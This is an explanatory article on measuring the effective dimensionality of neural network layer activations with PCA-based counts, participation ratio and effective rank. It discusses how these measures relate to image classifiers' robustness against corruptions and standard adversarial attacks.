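# Effective dimensionality of neural network activations and its relation to robustness

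## Neural activations, input perturbations and principal components

The effective dimensionality of a neural network layer is the number of directions along which the layer's responses to a set of inputs mainly vary. A layer may contain hundreds of units, but if those units rise and fall together, a few numbers describe most of the variation. Researchers have measured this quantity, mostly in image classifiers, to find out whether it helps explain robustness, which is how well a network keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change.

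### Layers, units and activations

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a neural network that classifies them takes 3,072 numbers as input, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative sums with zero, to produce its activation. The last layer produces ten scores, called logits, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

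Most image classifiers are convolutional. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which produces a map of activations where a simpler network would produce one number. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, averaged over each map when they computed how strongly a unit favours one class, so each map counted as one unit. This choice matters for any measure of dimensionality, because a layer with 64 maps of 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 units before averaging and 64 after.

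The activation matrix contains a layer's responses, with one row per input and one column per unit. For 10,000 test images and 64 units, it has 10,000 rows and 64 columns. A smaller matrix with invented values for four images and two units is enough to show how the later calculations work.

| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

### Average-case perturbations

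A perturbation is any change to an input. Leavitt and Morcos call it average-case if it wasn't designed to make the model fail, such as blur from a moving camera or noise in a photo taken in a dim room. They call it worst-case if someone computed it to make a particular network fail, which is more commonly called an adversarial attack.

Average-case robustness is easier to measure than worst-case robustness because it is a mean. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines it as a classifier's accuracy on corrupted inputs, averaged over a set of corruptions. The paper introduces 15 corruption algorithms in four groups, which are noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. For example, shot noise imitates the graininess caused by the discrete nature of light, frost imitates ice crystals on a lens, and pixelation imitates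 the enlargement of a low-resolution picture. Each algorithm has five severity levels, which gives 75 altered versions of each test image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's main benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies these corruptions to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The version for the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset is called CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR10C. They also supplied one extra corruption per group, and Leavitt and Morcos used a version of CIFAR10C with 19 corruption types. Every corrupted image has a clean original, so a researcher can run both through a network and subtract one activation matrix from the other to get a difference matrix.

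Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, since it is meant to measure how a network copes with unfamiliar ones. A network that is more accurate than another on clean images also tends to be more accurate on corrupted ones, even if corruption lowers both networks' accuracy equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore offer a relative score, which subtracts the clean error first. A plain average of accuracy on corrupted images is simpler and common, but it combines clean accuracy with the loss caused by corruption.

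### Worst-case perturbations and how to find them

Random sampling will not reliably find the most harmful change to an input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker instead searches for the failure directly, and to make that search well defined, researchers limit the size of the change. Most often they cap how far any single pixel value may move, which is called the L∞ limit and written ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

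The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list that gives, for each of the 3,072 pixel values, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. It then moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

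x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct class and L the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues use a single weighted sum to explain why the method is effective. If a unit has n weights of average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 0.96. Random changes of the same size, some up and some down, mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero and their typical effect is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so a change too faint to notice can still shift a network's internal sums substantially if the pixel changes all push the sum in the same direction.

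One step is exact only if the loss is a straight-line function of the input. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a better search has to keep recomputing it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

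The symbol Π stands for projection. Under an L∞ limit, this means clipping any pixel value more than ε from the original to the nearest edge of the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues restart the search from many random points within the limit to check that one run has not stopped at a poor local maximum. The step size and number of steps matter as much as ε, because forty steps of size 0.0001 can move a pixel by at most 0.004 from its starting value, about one brightness level, even if ε is much larger.

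Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took such settings out of the experimenter's hands. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed rules:

- Auto-PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them whenever progress stalls, then resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, which compares the gap between the leading logits with their overall spread. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged. The attack tries nine wrong classes as targets.
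- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any one of its four attacks succeeds. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) and the RobustBench leaderboard of robust models both use it.

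### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and still classifies correctly under every allowed change. An image that the network gets wrong before any change counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Nobody can check every allowed change to an ordinary image, so researchers report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under their attacks. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. A reported robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the attack, the type of limit and the value of ε.

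The bound can be very loose because of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't help an attack find harmful changes that do exist. The attack then fails and the network looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists three causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness inside the network, and computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Seven of the nine defences it examines, all from one 2018 conference, depended on gradient masking.

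Masking can also arise from the scale of the logits. Multiplying all ten logits by 1,000 doesn't change a network's predictions, but it pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 48.0%, and the full ensemble to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

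The order of those numbers is the warning sign, because the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as any black-box attack. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, or build attacks on a substitute network and hope that they transfer, and a white-box attacker can do all of this too. If a black-box attack breaks more images, the white-box search has missed attacks that exist, and Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of masking.

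Athalye and colleagues add other signs of masked gradients, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and an attack that still fails on some images when the perturbation size is unlimited. They caution that these signs may not reveal every case. The problem also affects studies of dimensionality, because if the networks with few active directions also happen to have masked gradients, a weak attack will produce a correlation between dimensionality and robustness that a better attack would remove.

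### Principal components

Variance measures how widely one unit's activations spread around their mean. In the table above, both units have a mean of 5. Unit A's deviations are 4, 2, −2 and −4, so its variance, the average of their squares, is 10. Unit B's variance is also 10. Covariance measures how far two units vary together. It is the average, across images, of the product of their deviations, which here is 8. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) treats the size of the covariance as a measure of redundancy, and here someone who knows unit A's activation can make a good guess at unit B's.

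If we plot each image as a point, with unit A on the horizontal axis and unit B on the vertical, two points fall at the upper right and two at the lower left, spread along the diagonal. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes to fit this shape. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread most, here the diagonal, where both units rise together. The second is perpendicular to it and measures the difference between the units. *Principal Component Analysis* (2016) also describes the two-dimensional case as a rotation that lays the data along the line of best fit. The variance is 18 along the diagonal and 2 across it, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variance in this two-unit layer. The total of 20 equals the sum of the two units' own variances, because rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between points.

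For a layer with d units the procedure is the same. Let aᵢ be the row of activations for input i, written as a column vector, let ā be the mean over N inputs, and form the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(aᵢ − ā)ᵀ

The diagonal of the covariance matrix C holds the units' variances, and the other entries hold their covariances. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. The eigenspectrum is these eigenvalues ordered from largest to smallest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The two-unit layer has the eigenspectrum (18, 2), whereas two uncorrelated units with the same variances would have (10, 10). The component count is how many eigenvalues, starting from the largest, must be added to reach a set share of the total variance, such as 95%.

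PCA does not use class labels, so a direction with little variance may still determine the classification. Suppose that images 1 and 3 show cats and images 2 and 4 show dogs. The second component separates the cats from the dogs perfectly, while the first, which has 90% of the variance, does not separate them at all.

### Two intuitions about dimensionality and robustness

Having fewer directions could plausibly make a network either more or less robust. It may leave a perturbation fewer ways to change the network's answer, but having more directions may spread the perturbation out so that it does less damage in any one of them. Leavitt and Morcos described both possibilities before their experiments, in terms of how many units carry information about the class.

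Extra activation directions can make a network less robust if they carry no evidence for the correct class. Suppose a network decides by summing its activations along k directions, and a perturbation can shift each activation by about 1. Suppose also that one direction contributes 10 in favor of the correct class, and the others contribute nothing but are still included in the sum. If k = 1, an attacker can lower the sum only to about 9, which doesn't change the answer. If k = 20, shifting every activation the same way lowers the sum by about 20, which flips the answer.

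If each of the twenty directions now supplies evidence worth 10, the total is 200. Independent random shifts of 1 in each direction partly cancel and add up to about 4.5, or roughly 2% of the evidence, compared with 10% for a single direction. An attacker who can push all twenty together can still shift the total by 20, which is 10% of the evidence. Extra directions could therefore plausibly help against blur and noise but be useless or harmful against an attack, depending on what those directions carry and whether the perturbation can reach them all at once. Even with real corruptions such as fog or blur, the effects need not cancel, because these corruptions alter many pixels in a coordinated way.

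A network can also spread its information over many units without spreading it over many principal components, so its activation matrix need not be high-dimensional. If two units, A and B, carry mostly the same signal, averaging them halves a disturbance that reaches only A, as expected from the dilution argument, but the pair still has only one main direction of variance.

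## Counting the components a layer needs

Researchers usually measure a layer's effective dimensionality with the component count, or with the component fraction, which is the count divided by the number of units in the layer. Both measures depend on the threshold, on how the researcher prepares the activation matrix and on how many inputs the matrix contains, so two studies of the same layer can report very different numbers.

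### From activations to a count

The calculation has six steps:

1. Run n inputs through the network and record the layer's d activations for each one, which gives an activation matrix with n rows and d columns.
2. Centre each column by subtracting its mean.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.
4. Sort them from largest to smallest and divide each by their total, which gives each component's share of the variance.
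5. Add up the shares from the top until the running total reaches the threshold. The number of components added is the component count.
6. Divide by d to get the component fraction.

Written as a formula, the count at threshold t is

k(t) = min{ k : λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ t · (λ₁ + … + λ_d) }

and the fraction is k(t)/d. As an example, take a layer of eight units whose eigenvalues add up to 10.

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Running total |
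|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 70% |
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 3% | 97% |
| 7 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 100% |

The running total passes 90% with 5 components, 95% with 6 and 99% with 7. As fractions of the total of 8 components, these counts are 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875.

The singular values s₁, s₂, … of the centred activation matrix give the same answer, because λᵢ = sᵢ²/n. Some programs divide by n − 1 instead, which scales every eigenvalue equally and doesn't change the shares. The *PCA* routine in the Python library scikit-learn can use either the singular values or the covariance matrix. The covariance method is fast when there are many more inputs than units, but it is impractical for very wide layers, because a layer with 65,536 activations has a covariance matrix with more than four billion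 entries.

A large set of inputs is less of a problem, since the covariance matrix doesn't require the whole activation matrix at once. Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, process inputs in batches and keep only running sums:

C = (1/n) Σ_b A_bᵀA_b − ā āᵀ

Here A_b holds the activations for batch b, and ā is the mean over all inputs. The sums are updated during training, so the activations come from slightly different versions of the network. To limit this effect, the sums are reset at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data).

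Papers also differ in what they call these quantities and in where they stop counting. Richter and colleagues call the component fraction "saturation", as does *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations* (2019). Garg, Panda and Roy (2018), in *A Low Effort Approach to Structured CNN Design Using PCA*, call the component count "significant dimensions". They use it to decide how many filters (sets of weights that each produce one map) a smaller network needs. Their algorithm counts the components for which the running total is still below the threshold. For the eight-unit layer at 95%, that gives five components instead of six. It gives zero if the first component alone passes the threshold, which probably explains why Garg and colleagues found layers with no filters when they lowered the threshold below 80% for one network. A difference of one component hardly matters in a layer of 512 units,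 but in a layer of eight it changes the fraction by 0.125.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold is a convention, and changing it can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second eight-unit layer has one eigenvalue of 9 and seven of 1/7 each. It needs one component for 90% of the variance, five for 95% and eight for 99%. The original layer needs more components than this at 90% and 95% but fewer at 99%. The count at a low threshold mainly reflects how dominant the leading components are, while the count at a high threshold is more sensitive to the many small components. Leavitt and Morcos used 95% and repeated their analysis at 90% and 99%. Their earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), used 90%.

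One way to choose a threshold is to measure how much variance a network needs to classify well. Richter and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG networks, a family of plain convolutional classifiers. After every hidden layer, they added a step that kept only the leading components needed to reach a given threshold. In 26 trained copies of the 13-layer version, keeping 99% of the variance in each layer lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average. They found no significant difference at 99.6%, and at 99.8% and 99.9% accuracy was about 0.2 points higher than in the original networks.

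These results suggest that a 95% count leaves out some directions that the classifier uses. The test is severe because it removes components from every layer at once, so errors can build up. A 95% count is still a reasonable summary of where most of the variance lies, but a perturbation along the directions that hold the other 5% could change the network's answer. At very high thresholds, the count becomes sensitive to tiny changes in the threshold. In 40 copies of the 19-layer VGG network, the counts for all layers added up to about 1,705 at 99.93% and 2,071 at 99.97%, out of 5,860 dimensions.

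In *Principal Component Networks*, Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020) gave an early demonstration of how few directions a wide layer may use. They counted every component with a variance above 0.1, an absolute cutoff rather than a share of the total variance. They first trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 450 hidden units, the network reached its peak accuracy of 98%, and just over 40 components passed the cutoff, about 9% of the layer's width.

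In a second experiment, Waleffe and Rekatsinas tracked a layer with 8,192 activations while a small convolutional network learned CIFAR-10. About 50 components passed the cutoff after two epochs, when test accuracy had already reached 70%. By the fifth epoch, about 200 components passed and test accuracy had peaked at 75%. The number of components then rose rapidly while the network overfitted, improving on its training images but not on new ones. Waleffe and Rekatsinas suspected that the directions added later were mostly noise. They supported this by rebuilding the network around the high-variance directions from early in training, which reduced it from 2.4 million parameters to about 102,000 and raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 77.3%.

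The number of components above an absolute cutoff depends on the scale of the activations, so these counts are hard to compare with k(t). In the eight-unit layer, seven eigenvalues exceed 0.1. If every activation doubles, the eigenvalues quadruple and all eight exceed 0.1, although each component still explains the same share of the variance. Activations often grow during training, so some of the increase from 50 to 200 components could have come from larger activations rather than from variance spreading over more directions. The count also doesn't show what share of the variance those components explain. In the MNIST network, about 410 components fell below the cutoff of 0.1, so their combined variance could have been as high as about 41.

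### Preparing the activation matrix

**Centring.** Skipping the centring step usually lowers the count. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their mean can be far from zero, and without centring the calculation counts that distance as variance. In the two-unit layer with the eigenspectrum (18, 2), both units have a mean of 5. Without centring, the eigenvalues become 68 and 2, so the first component's share rises from 90% to 97% and the 95% count falls from two to one.

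The dimensionality of a layer's activations depends on whether the columns or the rows are centred. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) call it "task dimensionality" after subtracting each unit's mean over inputs (centring the columns), and "neuron dimensionality" after subtracting each input's mean over units (centring the rows). The two are generally unequal, and the component count defined here corresponds to task dimensionality.

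**Rescaling.** If we multiply unit B's activations by 10 in the same two-unit layer, B accounts for nearly all the variance. The eigenvalues become about 1,006 and 4, and one component is enough even at 99%. The units in a ReLU network have no natural scale. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes that unit's variance 100 times larger. Two networks that behave identically on every image, clean or perturbed, can therefore have different component counts.

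*Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to divide each column by its standard deviation before PCA. The calculation then uses correlations instead of covariances, and *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical comparison of methods from chemistry, explains that rescaling a variable no longer has any effect. But a unit whose activation barely changes then has as much influence as the most responsive unit in the layer. scikit-learn's PCA centres the columns but doesn't rescale them, so standardising the activations is a separate step.

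**Convolutional maps.** Researchers turn a convolutional layer's maps into a matrix in several ways. For 10,000 images and 64 maps of 32 by 32 positions, the options are:

| Treatment | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Average each map | 10,000 | 64 |
| Flatten the maps, so each position is a column | 10,000 | 65,536 |
| Make each position a separate row | 10,240,000 | 64 |

Averaging removes information about where a feature appears. If a map responds to an edge on the left in half the images and equally strongly to an edge on the right in the others, its average is the same for every image, so it adds no variance. Flattening keeps this difference but makes the matrix very wide. Using a row for each position preserves variation within the image but ignores how activity at different positions is related. Garg and colleagues, Richter and colleagues, and Waleffe and Rekatsinas all use a row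 for each position in convolutional layers. Leavitt and Morcos don't say which treatment they used for PCA, so their fractions are hard to compare with those in other papers.

Garg and colleagues measure activations before the ReLU because they want to detect redundant filters, and the ReLU adds dimensions that don't depend on the number of filters. Suppose two units compute z and −z, where z is −2, −1, 1 or 2. Before the ReLU, all four points lie on one line, so the count is one at any threshold. After the ReLU, only one unit is active for each point. The first component then explains 91% of the variance, so the count at a 95% threshold is two. A ReLU can also lower the count if it sets a unit to zero for every input.

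**The set of inputs.** A component count depends on the inputs used to measure it, so it can change even when the network doesn't. Suppose the eight-unit layer's eigenspectrum comes from pictures of cats, and we add an equal number of pictures of ships whose activations have the same spread but a mean about 12.6 units further along the first component. The gap between the two means adds 40 to the first eigenvalue, raising it to 45 out of a total of 50. The 95% count falls from six to three, even though the total variance has increased fivefold. A count over all classes can therefore be lower than the count within each class.

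Image size also affects the fraction of components a layer needs. Richter and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10 images at three sizes. At the original 32 by 32 pixels, the fractions were high in the early layers and low in the later ones. Enlarging the images to 1,024 by 1,024 reversed this pattern, and at 224 by 224, the size the network was designed for, the fractions were more even. Because they trained a new network at each size, both the inputs and the learned weights contributed to these differences.

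### Layers of different widths

The component count and the component fraction can rank layers differently. Garg and colleagues measured a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, using a threshold of 99.9%. These are seven of its 13 convolutional layers:

| Layer | Filters | Component count | Component fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 11 | 17% |
| 2 | 64 | 42 | 66% |
| 4 | 128 | 118 | 92% |
| 7 | 256 | 249 | 97% |
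| 8 | 512 | 424 | 83% |
| 10 | 512 | 160 | 31% |
| 13 | 512 | 42 | 8% |

Between layers 7 and 8 the count rises from 249 to 424, but the fraction falls because the width doubles. Layers 2 and 13 have the same count but very different fractions. The count is better for measuring how many directions a layer uses, and the fraction is better for measuring how much of its available space the layer fills. A graph of the fraction against depth partly reflects the layer widths the designer chose. If two networks have identical designs, the one with the higher count at a given layer always has the higher fraction there too.

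Wide layers often have more filters than they need. Garg and colleagues trained a new VGG-16 with only as many filters in each layer as the component count, and it reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.1% for the original. Richter and colleagues report that the average fraction falls as a network gets wider and rises as its task gets harder. Halving the number of filters in ResNet18 raised its average fraction and slightly improved its accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A low fraction may therefore mean only that a layer is wider than its task requires. The fractions are repeatable for a given design and task, though. Richter and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet18 100 times each, and the pattern of fractions across the layers changed little from run to run.

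Dead units, which output zero for every input, also lower the fraction. A dead unit has no variance, so it adds a zero eigenvalue and leaves the component count unchanged, but it adds one to the width. If the eight-unit layer gains eight dead units, its 95% count stays at six and its fraction drops from 0.75 to 0.375.

Dead units are a particular concern for research on robustness. Leavitt and Morcos found that training on PGD attacks caused units to die, and that stronger attacks caused more to die. A lower component fraction in a robust network could therefore come from dead units, from stronger correlations among the remaining units, or from both. Reporting the component count, the number of live units, and the count as a fraction of live units would separate these possibilities. A unit that is dead on clean images may still respond to perturbed ones, so researchers should say which inputs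 they used to identify dead units.

### How many inputs are enough

After centring, the rows of the activation matrix add up to zero, so n inputs can vary along at most n − 1 directions. For any network, the component count can't exceed min(n − 1, d). With n = 1,000 inputs and d = 16,384 flattened activations, the highest possible fraction is 999/16,384, or about 6.1%. Even if all 999 directions had equal variance, 950 components would be enough to explain 95% of the total, which is a fraction of 5.8%.

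This ceiling can create a false trend from layer to layer. ResNet20, which Leavitt and Morcos trained on CIFAR-10, has three stages, whose layers have 16 maps of 32 by 32 positions, 32 maps of 16 by 16, and 64 maps of 8 by 8. Flattened, these layers have 16,384, 8,192 and 4,096 activations. With 1,000 images, the ceilings are 6.1%, 12.2% and 24.4%, so the fraction could appear to double at each stage just because the layers get smaller. Using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images removes the ceiling for the second and third stages but still limits the first to 61%.

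Making each position a separate row raises the maximum number of components that can be counted, but neighbouring positions in one image are not independent samples. Garg and colleagues recommend about 100 rows per filter. For a first layer with 64 filters, that is 6,400 rows, which seven CIFAR-10 images would provide. Seven images can't represent the variety of the dataset, so the number of images matters as well as the number of rows.

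Small samples also bias the count downward, even when it is well below the ceiling. PCA chooses the directions with the most variance in the sample, including chance variance, so the leading components appear to explain more variance than they would with unlimited data. For 64 uncorrelated units with equal variances, the true 95% count is 61. With only 100 inputs, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about the eigenvalues of random covariance matrices, predicts sample eigenvalues from about 0.04 to 3.2 times the true variance and a 95% count of about 47. With 6,400 independent inputs, or 100 per unit, the predicted count is 60 or 61.

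Chun and colleagues derived a simple approximation for this bias. It applies to the participation ratio, a related measure equal to the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If the true value is γ and a researcher samples P inputs and Q units, the measured value γ̂ roughly satisfies

1/γ̂ ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

The approximation assumes that P, Q and γ are large and that the activation vectors have similar lengths. The 1/Q term matters in neuroscience, where electrodes record only some of the neurons. Someone studying an artificial network can usually record every unit, which leaves the bias from using a limited number of inputs. With 100 inputs, layers whose true values are 50 and 200 would have measured values of about 33 and 67, which keeps them in the correct order but reduces a fourfold difference to a twofold one.

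The bias arises because the calculation compares each input with itself as well as with every other input. An input always matches itself perfectly, and these self-comparisons make up a larger share of the total in a small sample. Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by leaving out the self-comparisons, along with the equivalent terms for units. In simulated data with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

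They also tested the correction on Llama 3, a language model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and layers with 4,096 activations. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was much too low, but it still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The corrected estimate also revealed smaller differences between layers. These results give some support to comparing layers using the same small sample, but less to comparing absolute values.

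The correction doesn't apply directly to the component count, which depends on where the running total crosses a threshold. A more general check is to repeat the measurement on random subsets of the inputs, such as 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 images. If the count has levelled off by the largest subset, more images of the same kind are unlikely to change it much. If it is still rising, the reported figure is probably too low, and a comparison between networks should at least use the same images for each.

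Some researchers extrapolate when the count doesn't level off. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2016) did this for units in deep networks. It estimated dimensionality by comparing the eigenvalues of the response matrix with those of a shuffled copy, then repeated the estimate with different numbers of images and units and extrapolated to the value the estimates would approach with unlimited data. Chun and colleagues regard such extrapolation as ad hoc, and the result depends on the curve the researcher fits.

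## Other measures of effective dimensionality

The component count requires a threshold for how much variance to ignore. The participation ratio and the effective rank avoid this choice by giving every component some weight. The power-law exponent describes how quickly the eigenspectrum falls, and estimates of intrinsic dimension don't use the eigenspectrum. Which of two layers has the higher dimensionality can depend on the measure used.

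### Participation ratio and effective rank

Written as a formula, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

The participation ratio equals 1 if one component has all the variance and d if all d components have equal variance. For the eight-unit layer, whose eigenvalues range from 5 to 0.05 and sum to 10, it is 100/31.155, or about 3.2.

If pᵢ is component i's share of the variance, the participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ². *Differential Functionalism* (2026) explains the sum as a collision probability, which is the chance of drawing the same component twice when each draw picks a component with probability equal to its share. In the eight-unit layer, this chance is about 0.31, so the participation ratio is about 1/0.31.

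Adding a tiny eigenvalue raises a matrix's exact rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio, which is why Chun and colleagues describe it as a softer count. They also cite a finding that if the participation ratio is about N, the first N components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. The first three components of the eight-unit layer explain 80%. So the participation ratio is usually much lower than the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance, and this gap alone doesn't mean either number is wrong.

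Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure that uses entropy instead of squares:

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

For the eight-unit layer this is about 4.45. Roy and Vetterli wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly, so that an optimisation method could lower it, and they interpreted it using a 1960 result by Campbell. If R independent random vectors have this spectrum, multiplying one component from each, in every combination, gives 8ᴿ terms, but for large R only about 4.45ᴿ of them are needed for an accurate approximation. In that sense each vector has about 4.45 significant dimensions on average.

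The effective rank and the participation ratio both belong to the family (Σpᵢˢ)^(1/(1−s)), known in ecology as Hill numbers. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes that a smaller order s gives small values more influence. For the eight-unit layer, order 0 gives the exact rank of 8, the limit at order 1 gives the effective rank of 4.45, and order 2 gives the participation ratio of 3.2. As s goes to infinity, the result approaches 2, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) uses this ratio as another summary of effective dimension. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank. The two are equal when K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

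Published values are hard to compare because researchers apply these formulas to different quantities. Roy and Vetterli compute effective rank from a matrix's singular values, each divided by their sum. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, but those of the centred activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. Taking square roots brings the values closer to equal, so the effective rank of the eight-unit layer is 4.45 when computed from the covariance matrix and about 6.7 when computed from the activation matrix.

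*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports both versions. Its "RankMe" uses the singular values of the original activations, and its "covariance effective rank" uses squared singular values after centring and standardising. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) applies the participation-ratio formula to singular values, which would give 5.8 instead of 3.2 for the eight-unit layer. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) applies the formula to the singular values of a matrix of regression weights. *Differential Functionalism* calls the participation ratio "effective rank". In the comparisons below, both measures use covariance eigenvalues unless stated otherwise.

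### Layers that change places

Suppose layer P has one component with 60% of the variance and 50 more with 0.8% each, while layer Q has ten components with 10% each.

| Measure | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| 95% component count | 45 | 10 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 43 | 10 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 9.4 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 2.75 | 10 |

Layer P has more than four times as many dimensions as layer Q by the component count, but about a quarter as many by the participation ratio. P's 50 small components hold 40% of its variance, so most of them are needed to reach 95%. The participation ratio squares each component's share of the variance, which reduces each small share from 0.008 to 0.000064. Together, the small components add only 0.0032 to the sum of squares, while the large component adds 0.36. The effective rank is almost the same for both layers,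 unless it is computed from singular values, which makes it much higher for P.

If P came from a robust network and Q from a fragile one, a researcher could link robustness to either higher or lower dimensionality, depending on the measure. The count is more informative if small components affect the classification, as Richter and colleagues found by removing them from VGG networks. The participation ratio is more informative about whether a few directions dominate. Reporting both, or plotting the whole eigenspectrum, would show readers which kind of difference is present.

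There is also no general reason to expect any of these measures to track performance. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues compared several of them across the layers of seven video and multimodal models. RankMe had the strongest relationship with performance in classification and clustering, but no measure consistently predicted performance or reliably identified the best layer.

### Long tails and the power-law exponent

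Many eigenspectra have a long tail of small values. A common way to describe the tail is to fit a power law,

λₙ ∝ n^(−α)

where n is the component's rank and α is the exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −α. A small α means that variance is spread over many components, and a large α means that the first few hold most of it.

The case α = 1, in which the nth component has variance proportional to 1/n, gets particular attention because neuroscientists found roughly this pattern in the visual cortex of mice. Some researchers have since trained networks to reproduce it. The table gives the other measures for a layer of 1,000 units whose eigenspectrum follows a power law exactly.

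| Exponent α | 95% component count | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 905 | 787 | 510 |
| 1 | 688 | 180 | 34 |
| 2 | 12 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

At α = 1 the component count is about 20 times the participation ratio. The first component holds 13% of the variance and the first 34 hold 55%, but the rest is spread so thinly that it takes another 650 or so components to reach 95%. The tail also makes the count sensitive to the layer's width. With 10,000 units and the same exponent, the count rises about ninefold, to roughly 6,130, while the participation ratio rises only from 34 to 58. The ratio's slower growth agrees with Hadfield's analysis, in which it grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of the width for values that fall off as 1/n. Applying the participation-ratio formula to singular values instead gives 510 for the 1,000-unit layer.

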